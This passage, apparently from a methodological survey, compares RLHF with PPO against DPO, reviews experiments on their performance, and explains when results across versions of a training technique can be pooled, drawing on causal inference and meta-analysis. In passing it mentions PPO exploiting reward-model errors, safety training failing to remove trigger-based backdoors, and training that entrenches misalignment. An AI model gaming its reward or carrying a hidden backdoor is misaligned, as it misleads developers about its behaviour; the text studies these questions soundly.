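In the example, DPO can find the same probabilities as RLHF. If judges compare every pair of responses many times and choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the DPO loss is lowest when the probabilities are 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. For the best and worst responses, log(0.529/0.2) − log(0.179/0.5) is 2, which is the true difference in reward.

For RLHF and DPO to perform equally well in general, the labels have to follow the Bradley-Terry model, and there have to be enough comparisons to link all the responses the model might give and to train on reliably. The models have to be flexible enough to represent the right answer, and training has to find it exactly. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that the two methods perform equally well under these ideal conditions. Real training falls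 short of them in several ways.

The most obvious problem is that the comparisons may not cover every response. If judges compare only the first two responses in the example, the DPO loss makes the second about 1.63 times as probable as the first, but the loss is the same whether the third has a probability of 0.05 or 0.9. Xu and colleagues give a similar example in which the reference model never produces the third response. DPO can reach its lowest loss with a model that produces this response 90% of the time. The RLHF objective rules that out because its KL penalty is infinite when a model gives any probability to a response that the reference model never produces.

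Reinforcement learning doesn't fully solve the coverage problem. A reward model may also misscore a type of response that no judge has seen, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that PPO can exploit such mistakes. But PPO trains on the responses the model actually writes, so the penalty applies to them directly.

A shortage of labels also causes overfitting. If a dataset contains only one comparison of two responses, the loss keeps falling as the probability of the rejected response approaches zero, whatever the true difference in reward. The loss for fitting a reward model has the same weakness. In both cases, developers rely on limits such as a short training run to prevent overfitting.

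The derivation also assumes that the model can represent any set of probabilities. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) makes this explicit in its account of DPO, which finds the exact solution by optimising over all possible policies. A real network has a fixed size and structure, and Shi and colleagues show that the better method then depends on which model is too limited. If the reward model can represent the true rewards but the assistant cannot represent the best policy, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF and sometimes better. If both are too limited, either method can do better.

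An experiment tested this with GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and used another GPT-2 model as the true source of rewards. RLHF did better when the first half of the assistant's layers were frozen, and DPO did better when the reward model was restricted. These models are small by current standards, but the experiment changes one limitation at a time, which larger comparisons seldom do.

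Shi and colleagues also give a reason to expect RLHF to need less data than DPO. They constructed a task in which rewards depend on only k of a response's d features. The error of a suitable reward model then shrinks roughly as k log d / n, where n is the number of comparisons, while DPO's error shrinks only as d / n. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, the reward model's error would be about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants. In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, the separate reward model did better than DPO's implicit one as data became scarcer.

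Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods are equivalent only under an additional condition, that the best policy under the RLHF objective must itself favour the responses people prefer. This condition can fail. If the reference model gives the worse of two responses a probability of 0.9, and the better one has a reward that is higher by 1, the optimal policy with β = 1 gives the better response a probability of only 0.23. Yang and colleagues conclude that the two methods have different objectives in such cases. Their example of a bad outcome is sound, but this conclusion is too strong, because if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the DPO loss is lowest at the same 0.23 and both methods have the same problem. Their more practical point is that DPO's updates get weaker as the model improves on its reference, so a training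 run may stop while the model still favours the worse response.

### Comparisons of PPO and DPO, 2023 to 2024

Since the two methods agree only in ideal conditions, it takes experiments to find out which works better. The first results favoured DPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-J with each method to summarise Reddit posts, then asked GPT-4 to compare its summaries with ones written by people. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. In a direct comparison, human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time.

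Two larger comparisons in 2024 instead favored PPO over DPO. Xu and colleagues tested both methods on dialogue, safety and programming, with models of up to 34 billion parameters. On dialogue, GPT-4 rated PPO's response better in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. Iterative DPO narrowed the gap to 36% against 28%.

The difference was much larger in programming. On a set of competition problems, the SFT model solved 15.2%, PPO raised this to 22.4%, and DPO reduced it to zero. The DPO model often wrote meaningless fragments of code. It was trained on pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, which other people had written. That explains at most part of the failure, because iterative DPO on the model's own programs still solved only 3.2%.

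In the programming tasks that Xu and colleagues present as tests of RLHF, PPO's reward came from running programs against test cases, with no human judgment of the programs. In strict terminology, this is RLVR. The result is good evidence that PPO can make better use of a reliable automatic reward, but much weaker evidence about learning from human preferences.

Ivison and colleagues ran a closer comparison. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open SFT model, and used the same labelled pairs for both methods. DPO trained on the pairs directly, while PPO used a reward model fitted to them and prompts from the same dataset. They did this with five datasets and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks. PPO had the higher average on every dataset, by 0.7 points overall, a statistically significant difference.

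| Study | Starting model and data | Measure | DPO | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rafailov and colleagues | GPT-J, Reddit summaries | Wins against human summaries | 61% | 57% |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, dialogue | Score from a separate reward model | 0.611 | 0.718 |
| Xu and colleagues | Code Llama 34B, competition problems | Problems solved | 0% | 22.4% |
| Ivison and colleagues | Tülu 2 13B, Chatbot Arena votes | Benchmark average | 54.7 | 55.9 |
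| Ivison and colleagues | Tülu 2 13B, Anthropic's comparisons | Benchmark average | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Ivison and colleagues | Tülu 2 13B, UltraFeedback | Benchmark average | 61.0 | 62.2 |

The overall average hides differences between skills. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding and 2.3 higher in safety, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Someone interested mainly in truthful answers could reasonably have chosen DPO on the same evidence.

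The data mattered more than the algorithm. Ivison and colleagues used DPO with 14 datasets and got average scores from 51.5 to 61.0. Fourteen datasets would be expected to produce a wider range than two algorithms, but even among the five datasets used with both DPO and PPO, the averages differed by 6.3 points under each algorithm. The lowest average came from training on votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models. Those votes reduced the model's safety score from 91.8 to 58.1.

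The choices within PPO also mattered more than the choice between PPO and DPO. In a further experiment with Llama 3 8B, the SFT model averaged 61.3 and DPO raised this to 64.1. PPO with a large reward model reached 65.8. With the same reward model and a broader mix of training prompts, PPO scored 58.9, worse than no preference training. On introductory programming problems, Xu and colleagues' first PPO setup reduced the success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%, but changes that included a larger batch size raised it to 44.4%. A researcher who had tested only the weaker version in either study would have concluded that PPO does harm.

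Other work from 2024 studied fresh and stored data separately from the choice of algorithm. According to Ivison and colleagues, Tang and colleagues used one preference algorithm, IPO (a relative of DPO), and compared a fixed dataset with several ways of updating or reordering the data during training. Ivison and colleagues also report that Tajwar and colleagues found fresh samples important when the best responses are far from what the starting model tends to write. This fits the programming results, where a model may rarely produce a correct solution at first.

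### What later work found

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly tried to explain when each method wins. Shi and colleagues use their theory to explain the earlier disagreement. They argue that DPO beat PPO in the 2023 paper because the reward model was weak, and that PPO won later because the reward signals were better. That is probably part of the explanation, but a weak reward model cannot explain one of the 2023 experiments, on writing positive film reviews. Rafailov and colleagues also gave PPO the true reward in that experiment, and DPO still did better. Poorly chosen PPO settings might explain the result, given how much Xu and colleagues gained by changing theirs.

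In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) asks why iterative DPO generally beats DPO on stored data. Iterative DPO trains on fresh responses, but it also usually adds an explicit preference model to label them, and Zhang's controlled experiments identify this model as a key factor. Xu and colleagues made both changes together in their iterative DPO experiments, so their improvement from 71.8% to 99.9% safe responses doesn't show how much the fresh data helped.

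Some separate evidence suggests that explicit reward models work better on unfamiliar material. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) cites research in which DPO's implicit reward model was up to 7% less accurate than explicit ones at ranking responses on data unlike its training data. Ivison and colleagues found that better reward models brought surprisingly small gains in the finished assistant, so a difference in ranking accuracy may not carry over in full.

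Fresh responses seem to help when a model must follow a strict format. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares DPO on stored pairs with GRPO on fresh responses, in a task where a language model adjusts the sound of audio. With a low β, DPO often failed to produce correctly formatted output on unfamiliar inputs. GRPO produced the correct format every time, even with no KL penalty, because each badly formatted response immediately received a negative reward. DPO only compared the two responses in each stored pair and did nothing to control other responses. The task is narrow, but it shows that a value of β that is safe in one procedure can be too low in another.

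Some researchers still defend training on stored data. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) accepts that online methods sometimes do better, but argues that offline methods without DPO's particular faults might close the gap. It also notes that many papers favouring online training recommend an online form of DPO, so their objection is to stored data, not to the DPO loss.

Well-tuned PPO has usually done somewhat better than DPO on general benchmarks when both had the same labelled data, and much better on programming with an automatic reward. The gap on general benchmarks is small enough that a different dataset, reward model or set of prompts can reverse it. Yet the oldest result, which favoured DPO, is still cited as a general finding. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) states that evaluations have suggested PPO performs worse than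 DPO, and cites only the 2023 paper.

### Strict and broad uses of the name

Researchers who use "RLHF" in the strict sense exclude DPO, because it involves no reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that some people count DPO as a form of RLHF, but they reserve the name for the two-stage procedure with a reward model because they need to separate the two methods to study how they differ. The strict sense is also the right one for claims about a mechanism that only the two-stage procedure has. For example, the divergence that Bai and colleagues saw after 150,000 samples came from training against a separate reward model. Expecting the same pattern from DPO would require a separate argument.

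Xu and colleagues use the name broadly, dividing RLHF into "reward-based" methods such as PPO and "reward-free" methods such as DPO. This broad use helps with questions about the preferences themselves. If crowd workers tend to reward long answers, both methods will learn from that tendency, so a study of the workers' choices is relevant to both. The benchmark results of Ivison and colleagues also support a broad grouping for some purposes, because a model's preference dataset was a better guide to its general performance than whether its developers used PPO or DPO.

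Researchers also disagree about whether RLHF requires human feedback. Coyne regards reinforcement learning from AI feedback as distinct from RLHF, but applies the same analysis to RLHF and DPO because both can learn from human judgements. Rafailov and colleagues contrast DPO with RLHF, but mention human and AI feedback together when they introduce RLHF methods. They differ over which part of the name matters, the reinforcement learning that is missing when a model is trained with DPO on human comparisons, or the human feedback that is missing when one is trained with PPO on an AI's comparisons.

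Ivison and colleagues write "learning from preferences" instead of "RLHF", since all versions use preferences but some lack human judges or reinforcement learning. Their term is better for claims about every version. For a narrower claim, it is safest to name the algorithm and the source of the judgements, as in "PPO against a reward model fitted to crowd workers' comparisons" or "DPO on stored pairs ranked by an AI model".

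## When results from different procedures may be averaged

When researchers pool the measured effects of a technique, they get a weighted average over its versions. The weights depend on which studies exist, so they can differ greatly from the mix of versions in the models people use.

In an invented example, one label covers two versions of a technique. Version A reduces the rate of harmful answers by 20 percentage points, and version B increases it by 10. If 80% of the studies use A, the rest use B, and every study counts equally, the average effect is 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × 10 = −14 points. But if developers use B for 90% of deployed models and A for the rest, the expected effect across all deployed models is 0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × 10 = +7 points.

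| Share of version A | Share of version B | Average effect (invented) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% (the studies) | 20% | −14 points |
| 50% | 50% | −5 points |
| One third | Two thirds | 0 |
| 10% (the deployed models) | 90% | +7 points |

Both averages are correct, but neither describes any single model, because the effect on each model is either −20 or +10. On average, the technique made deployed models more harmful, but a reader who took −14 as "the effect of the technique" would expect that it had made them safer.

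This kind of mismatch is likely in alignment research because leading developers pay professionals for preference data, while a researcher with a small budget is more likely to use a public dataset. A meta-analysis, which combines separate studies statistically, can add another distortion because it usually gives more weight to studies with smaller standard errors. This weighting makes sense if all the studies estimate the same number. But if they test different versions, B could count for more merely because its researchers used more test prompts.

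### Multiple versions of a treatment

Medical researchers have a theory for this problem, because "surgery" and "exercise" also cover many procedures. It starts from potential outcomes, the outcomes a patient would have under each possible treatment. Y(1) is the outcome with the treatment, and Y(0) is the outcome without it. Under the *consistency* condition, if the patient gets the treatment, the outcome doctors observe is Y(1).

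The condition can fail because it assumes that Y(1) has a single value. Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference*, imagine a man who gains 20 kilograms between the ages of 35 and 40. If he gains it by exercising less, he has a fatal heart attack at 49, but if he gains it by eating more, he has no fatal heart attack before 50. "The effect of gaining 20 kilograms" therefore has no single value for him. Researchers who overlook such differences compare "different treatments under the same label", in the words of *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes*.

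*Toward New Directions in Human Biology* explains that consistency allows versions of a treatment to differ, as long as the differences don't meaningfully change its effect. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, write the potential outcome as Y(a, k), where a is the treatment and k the version. If Y(a, k) is the same for every k, the version is irrelevant to that outcome, though it can still matter for another. In the comparison by Ivison and colleagues, the choice between PPO and DPO mattered little for the overall average but more for coding.

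Even when versions matter, an average over them can have a causal meaning. VanderWeele and Hernan define the overall effect as

E[Y(1, K(1))] − E[Y(0, K(0))]

Here K(1) is the version a person would get under the treatment, and K(0) the version they would get under the control. In the invented example, K(1) is A for 80% of the models in the studies, which gives −14. VanderWeele and Hernan prove that ordinary methods can estimate this quantity even if nobody recorded the versions, but researchers have to adjust for the usual confounders and for anything that influences both whether someone gets the treatment and which version they get. A patient's health plan, for example, may affect both the chance of having surgery and the choice of surgeon. For released language models, the developer's budget could play the same role. Assigning the treatment at random removes the problem.

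The effect of a treatment that bundles several versions is the average change expected if the treatment were used more widely with its versions in the same proportions. This doesn't mean that any one version has that effect, or that a particular part of the procedure causes it. VanderWeele and Hernan add that "better on average than control" always depends on how versions are currently assigned. The control can have versions too, and a rare one might work better than every version of the treatment. In alignment research, an unusually careful SFT procedure could do better than every kind of preference training even if SFT did worse on average.

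Researchers who know which version each study used can also estimate the effect under a different mix of versions, as the calculation of +7 did. They must assume that each version has the same effect in deployed models as in the studies, and they can't do it for a version that nobody tested. Hernán and Robins give the example of a planned heart transplant programme whose surgeons have all done at least ten transplants in the past five years. If every surgeon in the available data has done between five and nine, the data contain no examples of the planned treatment. Researchers can use the data only if they assume that the extra experience makes no difference.

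### How specific a treatment has to be

In 2016 Hernán illustrated the need for well-defined treatments with the question "Does water kill?". The question has no useful answer until someone specifies the water, since a drink from London's Broad Street pump could be fatal during the cholera outbreak of 1854. Hernán and Robins recommend refining a causal question until "no meaningful vagueness remains". Researchers studying running, for example, should specify its duration and intensity but needn't specify whether people run clockwise or anticlockwise round the park. They admit that no test can show when a definition is precise enough, so experts decide using what they know at the time and may be wrong.

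Even a written protocol can leave out something important. Hernán and Robins imagine two randomised trials of the same operation, with identical populations and instructions. In the first, experienced surgeons operate on the high-risk patients and almost nobody dies. In the second, patients get a surgeon regardless of risk, and many die. The results differ because the protocol didn't specify how to match patients with surgeons. Similarly, Xu and colleagues' two PPO setups had opposite effects on programming because their settings differed.

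Some epidemiologists think this demand for precision goes too far. Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016) warn in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* that it would restrict the questions researchers ask and the evidence they accept. Researchers combined many kinds of evidence to establish that smoking causes lung cancer, and they considered high cholesterol a cause of heart disease long before statins could treat it. The critics also object to limiting causes to things people can change, since heat waves cause deaths even though people can't change them. Tyler VanderWeele and co-authors replied that an intervention must be well defined but need not be humanly feasible. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) answered in *Authors' Reply to* VanderWeele and others that the approach leaves unclear what an intervention is and what makes one well defined. The computer scientist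 Judea Pearl goes further. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* he describes a framework in which causal relations exist whether or not anyone intervenes.

For alignment techniques, the dispute about vagueness matters more than the one about feasibility, because developers do train models. The critics are right that a loosely defined cause can be real, so evidence about a broad label may show that something in the training changes a behaviour. But a figure such as −14 points requires a more precise definition, because it changes with the mix of versions the label covers. Some labels are also worse than others. "DPO on these pairs from this checkpoint" names an action, while "aligned", one of the categories in *Coopshift*, is closer to "obese" because it names a state that a model could have reached in many ways.

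### Measuring how much the versions differ

Meta-analysis has several statistics for heterogeneity, meaning real differences in effect beyond what chance would produce. Suppose the invented example has ten studies, eight of A and two of B, each with a standard error of 3 points, and, for simplicity, that each happens to measure its version's effect exactly. The average is −14 points.

Cochran's Q adds up the squared distances of the results from their average, after dividing each by the study's squared standard error. If all ten studies estimated the same effect, Q would be around 9, one less than the number of studies. Here it is 160. I² converts this into the share of the observed variation that chance does not explain:

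I² = (Q − 9) / Q = 151 / 160 = 94%

I² depends on the precision of the studies as well as the differences between them, so it does not show how large those differences are. With standard errors of 12 points instead of 3, the same ten results would give a Q of 10 and an I² of only 10%. The between-study variance, τ² (tau squared), measures the spread of the true effects. With the original standard errors of 3 points, a common method estimates τ² as 151, or a standard deviation of about 12 points.

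The spread also affects how to read the average. Taking it into account, the average has a standard error of 4 and a 95% confidence interval from about −22 to −6. That interval describes the uncertainty in the average, and it appears to show that the technique is safe to use. A *prediction interval* estimates where the true effect in a new study would fall. A common formula is

average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

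where SE is the standard error of the average and t is about 2.31 for ten studies. This gives a range from −44 to +16, so a new study could well find that the technique does harm. The lower end is misleading, because the formula assumes that effects follow a bell curve and neither version has an effect anywhere near −44. Even so, the interval gives a warning that the average and its confidence interval do not.

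The gap between the two intervals can also be large in real data. *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (2025) combined 20 studies of sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a text is positive or negative. The average accuracy was 0.80, with a confidence interval from 0.75 to 0.85, and about 71% of the variation was between studies. If the studies had roughly equal weight, this confidence interval implies that their averages had a standard deviation of about 0.11. A new study could plausibly have an accuracy anywhere from below 0.6 to nearly 1.

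Subgroup analysis averages each group of studies separately to look for the source of the differences. In the invented example, grouping the studies by version would remove all the heterogeneity. *Learning study similarity to investigate heterogeneity in meta-analysis using LLMs* (2026) proposes using language models to find groups of similar studies before pooling. This might help where procedures differ in many ways at once, but the method can only use the details that the studies report.

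Network meta-analysis combines studies that compare different pairs of procedures. If one study compares A with no training and another compares B with no training, together they give an indirect comparison of A and B. Component network meta-analysis divides each procedure into parts and estimates the effect of each part. Its simplest form assumes that these effects add up. That assumption can fail, as in the safety results of Xu and colleagues, where imitating safe responses helped much more before DPO than before PPO. A single estimate for that step would be wrong in at least one case, so the analyst would have to add an interaction term.

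### Why alignment studies rarely support these methods

All of these methods need many independent results, but alignment papers often report dozens of numbers from a handful of models. Suppose a review has 20 results, five from each of four base models, and results from the same base model have a correlation of 0.8. For estimating an average, those 20 results are worth about five independent ones, since 20 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) ≈ 4.8. With only three independent studies, the multiplier t in the prediction interval is 12.7, compared with 2.31 with ten, which usually makes the interval too wide to be useful.

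Separate papers may not be independent either. If two teams train on UltraFeedback, a fault in its AI-generated scores can affect both sets of results, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Two teams that use the same teacher model have a similar problem.

The papers also measure different things. Xu and colleagues report the percentage of safe responses, Ivison and colleagues an average across 11 benchmarks, and Karouzos and colleagues how far apart outputs are in meaning. Converting these results to a common scale doesn't make them measures of the same behaviour. Many papers also leave out the details needed to identify which version of a procedure they used. An experiment that changes one part of a procedure while holding the rest constant is usually more informative than a meta-analysis of such papers.

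### The dispute over psychotherapy

Psychologists argued about the same problem in the 1970s. Smith and Glass (1977), in *Meta-Analysis of Psychotherapy Outcome Studies*, combined 375 controlled studies of ten types of therapy. To put measures of anxiety, self-esteem and school grades on one scale, they divided the difference between treated and untreated patients by the standard deviation of the untreated group. The 833 resulting effects averaged 0.68, so the average client ended up better off than about 75% of untreated people. The effects had a standard deviation of 0.67, almost as large as the average, and 12% were negative.

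Smith and Glass defended mixing the outcomes partly by imagining a senator who has to vote on funding and asks what kind of effect therapy has "on anything". They also recorded each outcome so they could separate them again. For instance, therapy reduced fear and anxiety by about 1 standard deviation and improved general adjustment by about 0.6.

They found few differences between types of therapy. Behavioural therapies seemed to do better than the others by 0.2, but the researchers who tested them measured results sooner and relied more on subjective measures. In the roughly 50 studies that tested both kinds under the same conditions, the difference was only 0.07, so most of the apparent advantage came from how researchers tested the therapies.

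Hans Eysenck, a psychologist who had long argued that nobody had shown psychotherapy to work, replied with a letter titled *An Exercise in Mega-Silliness* (1978). He objected that most of the studies were poorly designed and "dissimilar with respect to nearly all the vital parameters". He also argued that recovery without treatment varied between types of patient and that therapists' ratings of their own patients were unreliable. Albert Bandura complained that Smith and Glass had mixed apples and oranges, which became a standard objection to meta-analysis.

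Glass and Kliegl (1983), in *An Apology for Research Integration in the Study of Psychotherapy*, answered the critics with a larger collection of 475 studies and 1,761 effects. They argued that researchers should test whether a difference between studies matters. Studies with strong designs had an average effect of 0.88, compared with 0.78 for weak ones, so poor design did not explain the benefits. They denied assuming that all therapies were alike, and would have liked to separate more kinds of therapy, therapist and client, but the original researchers had not recorded the necessary details. Their main defence was that they were answering practical policy questions, which did not require the studies to share a theory. They admitted that the 1980 book on this collection had gone too far in drawing conclusions about why therapies seemed equally effective.

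Glass was right in principle, because anyone can check whether apples and oranges differ in the respect that matters. But the check only works for differences that somebody recorded, and Eysenck's objection still applies to the rest. The larger collection also supported his complaint about subjective measures, since the most subjective group gave an average effect of 1.19 and the least subjective 0.55. It did not settle whether the types of therapy were equally effective. In experiments that tested them side by side, behavioural therapies now had an advantage of 0.19. Across all the studies, the averages ranged from 0.14 for reality therapy, where all nine effects came from a single study, to 2.38 for one group of cognitive therapies.

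The overall average effect in the larger collection was 0.85, and Glass and Kliegl give its standard error as 0.03. That figure follows from treating all 1,761 effects as independent. If the effects within each study were perfectly correlated, the standard error would be nearly twice as large. The baseline also matters, because placebo treatments alone had an average effect of 0.56 compared with no treatment.

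Meta-analysis remained in use despite the dispute, and Wampold (2013) calls it an accepted standard for combining studies. A review of "safety training" could adopt the better practices from that example by recording every known difference between procedures and giving extra weight to comparisons made within one study.

### The case for pooling

If the versions have similar effects, pooling makes those effects much easier to detect. Suppose a technique reduces a harm rate by 5 points and each study has a standard error of 4. A single study would find a statistically significant effect only about 24% of the time. Pooling ten such studies would raise that to about 98%. Someone who treated each study as a test of a separate version might see mostly non-significant results and wrongly conclude that the technique rarely works.

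Splitting results by procedure makes false discoveries more likely. The procedure behind "RLHF" involves at least eight choices. If none of them affected the result and an analyst tested each at the usual 5% level, the chance of finding at least one spurious difference would be about 34%, assuming the tests were independent. An analyst who can also choose among several behaviours and baselines will almost always find some subgroup in which the technique looks good or bad. Choosing the subgroups before seeing the results reduces this risk, and so does using the pooled average unless there is good evidence that the subgroups differ.

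An average over procedures is useful when a decision is about the whole class. VanderWeele and Hernan describe a patient who can choose surgery but not the surgeon, and so needs the average result over surgeons. Policymakers who compare surgery with radiation also need an average, since the best surgeon can't perform every operation. A regulator also needs one when considering a rule that requires safety training but lets each company decide how to do it. That average should weight each version of the training by how often companies would choose it under the rule, and include cheap versions that satisfy only the rule's wording. A developer that can choose its own procedure has less use for the average, because software is easier to copy than a surgeon's skill.

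### Claims that a technique works or fails

An average cannot settle a claim about every version. One version that works refutes the claim that "nothing of this kind works", even if the average effect is zero or harmful. Likewise, "every version works" is false if one version fails. But one version's result can't show that all versions fail or that most of them work.

A single successful counterexample needs to be replicated, because researchers who test 20 useless versions at the 5% level should expect about one to appear to have an effect by chance. It also has to concern the same behaviour and standard of success as the claim. A procedure that halves the rate of harmful answers refutes the claim that such training has no effect, but not the claim that such training never removes the harmful behaviour completely.

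Repeated failures don't establish that no version of a technique works. If ten versions chosen at random all fail, the 95% upper limit on the share of versions that work is still about 26%. Researchers also don't choose versions at random, and ten similar procedures may all fail for the same reason. Explaining a failure can support the claim that none work better than finding more failures, if the cause is something every version must include rather than a small dataset or a poor choice of β.

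People usually make claims about alignment techniques without specifying whether they hold in every case or on average. "RLHF makes models sycophantic" could mean that it always does, usually does, does so on average, or did so in one well-known experiment. Each reading needs different evidence, so the first step is to ask which one the author means.

### Four questions to ask before pooling

For claims about the size or direction of an effect, the answers to the following questions determine whether to pool results, split them or withhold judgement.

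1. **Do the studies measure the same behaviour against a comparable baseline?** If not, split the results by behaviour or baseline, and ask the remaining questions about each group.

2. **Is it clear which version each study used?** If not, withhold judgement about the technique and describe the results for the particular models. An average without this information makes sense only if the studies already reflect the mix of versions that the decision concerns.

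3. **Are the effects similar across versions, with enough independent models to tell?** Decide in advance how large a difference would matter. If the evidence rules out a difference that large, pool. If it shows one, go to the fourth question. If it does neither, withhold judgement on the general claim and report the results separately. A non-significant difference is not enough to establish similarity. If two estimates each have a standard error of 10 points, they can differ by 25 points without the difference being significant.

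4. **Is the decision about the whole class, and is the mix of versions known?** If so, calculate an average with weights that match that mix, and report the range of effects beside it. If someone can choose the version, or if nobody knows the mix, split.

One experiment in *The Alignment Tax* (2026) shows how to apply these questions. It sampled ten answers to each of 200 prompts from three instruction-tuned models and measured how often the answers were alike. The rate was 28.5% for Qwen3-14B, 5.5% for LLaMA-3.2-3B and 1.0% for Mistral-7B. The paper concludes that the experiment confirms that alignment reduced diversity, but the only base model tested was Qwen's, which also had a rate of 1.0%. The comparison therefore fails the first question for the LLaMA and Mistral models, because their differences from Qwen's base model could come from their own pretraining.

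Qwen's increase from 1.0% to 28.5% is good evidence that its post-training made answers more alike. It cannot show which stage was responsible, because Qwen's developers did not publish a checkpoint from after SFT alone. The average of the three rates, 11.7%, would not describe any of the models. *The Alignment Tax* rightly advises practitioners to measure the effect separately for each model.

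## Separating the procedure from the starting model and the code

When post-training changes a model, as it did Qwen3-14B, the cause could be the data, the algorithm, a detail in the code or something the model had already learned. Researchers can find out which by training again with one or more of these changed, but each way of doing this leaves some explanations untested.

### Ways to isolate a cause

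An *ablation* removes one part of a procedure and leaves the rest unchanged. If a model's behaviour changes when researchers drop the KL penalty, the penalty matters in that procedure. This doesn't show that the penalty is enough on its own or matters in other procedures. Removing one part can also change another. For example, removing documents about a constitution shortens training unless other text replaces them.

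A *swap* replaces one part with an alternative, so the amount of training can stay the same. For example, researchers can swap the labels in preference data to test whether judges' choices make a model sycophantic. A swap only compares a part with its replacement, so finding that DPO does worse than PPO doesn't show that DPO does harm.

A *factorial*, or crossed, design tests every combination of the options. This reveals interactions, where the effect of one part depends on another. The figures in this invented example are rates of harmful answers.

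| | No preference training | Preference training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No SFT on safe responses | 30% | 30% |
| SFT on safe responses | 30% | 10% |

The two parts work only together. A researcher who tests each part alone would conclude that both are useless. One who removes each part in turn from the full procedure would credit each with 20 points, or 40 in total, although the full procedure lowered the rate by only 20. The interaction is the effect of SFT with preference training minus its effect without it, or (10 − 30) − (30 − 30) = −20 points. Xu and colleagues' safety results contain a real interaction, between imitating safe responses first and the choice of DPO or PPO.

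Factorial designs require a lot of training and evaluation. If each figure in the table had a standard error of 3 points, the average effect of SFT would also have a standard error of 3, but the interaction would have one of 6. The number of combinations doubles with each extra part. Two options for each of the eight choices behind "RLHF" would give 256 procedures, whereas removing one part at a time requires only nine.

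Any of these comparisons can mislead if the two sides get different amounts of data, compute or tuning, and researchers usually can't match all three. Ivison and colleagues used the same labelled pairs for PPO and DPO, but PPO used more compute. Their result therefore shows which method makes better use of the labels, but not which would perform better with the same amount of compute.

Repeating a run with different random seeds shows how much the result varies by chance. If results vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each procedure is run three times, the difference between the two procedures' average results would have to exceed about 11 points to be statistically significant. Running more seeds doesn't show whether the result would hold for another model or dataset.

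Comparing a developer's released checkpoints takes the least compute, because it requires no training. It can show at which stage a behaviour changed, as it did for the variety of Olmo 3's outputs. But it can't separate the effects of the data and the algorithm within a stage, or show how a stage would have changed the model if the stages had run in a different order.

### Code details in PPO and TRPO

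*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) used a factorial design to question a well-known result in reinforcement learning. PPO had replaced an older algorithm, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), partly because it earned higher rewards. Both algorithms try to stop the model from changing too much in one update. TRPO limits the KL divergence between successive versions of the model, while PPO uses clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set ratio. Most people credited clipping for PPO's higher rewards.

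The standard PPO code also contained at least nine details that the original paper barely described or left out, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. Engstrom and colleagues first tested all 16 on/off combinations of four of these details on two tasks in which a simulated robot learns to walk. They trained five agents for each combination at each of several learning rates. Reward scaling, how the network's weights were initialised and the falling learning rate each made a significant difference.

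They then crossed the algorithm with the code details on three tasks, training at least 80 agents for each average reward below.

| Task | TRPO | TRPO with details | PPO without details | PPO with details |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 3,050 | 2,735 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,466 | 2,142 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1,030 | 674 | 806 |

The usual comparison was between the TRPO column and the last column, and PPO wins it every time. On Hopper, PPO's advantage is 470, and adding the details to TRPO closes 423 of that. On Walker2d, adding the details to TRPO closes about half the gap, but removing them from PPO eliminates it. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the details account for most of PPO's advantage. These figures fit that conclusion, although no single percentage describes the share, because it varies with the task and with whether the details are added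 to TRPO or removed from PPO.

The researchers also say that the choice of algorithm had no significant effect once the details were the same. The Humanoid results don't support this, because TRPO with the details beat PPO by 224 and the confidence intervals are far apart. Unequal tuning may explain some of that difference, since they searched for the best combination of details for TRPO but gave PPO the standard set.

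A further test removed clipping from PPO and searched for the implementation details that worked best without it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the result as indistinguishable from full PPO. That is roughly true on Hopper and Humanoid, but on Walker2d the average reward fell from 3,292 to 2,867, and the confidence intervals did not overlap.

The details also changed how the algorithm behaved during training. On Humanoid, the divergence between successive versions of the model kept rising under PPO without the details, but under standard PPO it peaked halfway through training and then fell. According to the same survey, later researchers listed 37 details needed to reproduce PPO's results on Atari games. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that "the implementation is part of the algorithm".

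These experiments used small networks that control simulated robots, so the sizes of the effects don't carry over to language models. But the same problem arises there. Xu and colleagues found that changing PPO's settings made it improve performance on programming problems instead of reducing it. Whether safety training removes a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, can also depend on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

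### The same training on a base model and an instruct model

The starting model can matter as much as the code. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven methods of consistency training, a name for methods that train a model to give consistent answers across different samples or prompts, mostly without human labels. In five of them, the model writes responses, a rule selects, filters or revises them, and the model trains on the result. One rule keeps the response to which the model assigns the highest probability, and another has the model revise its own draft.

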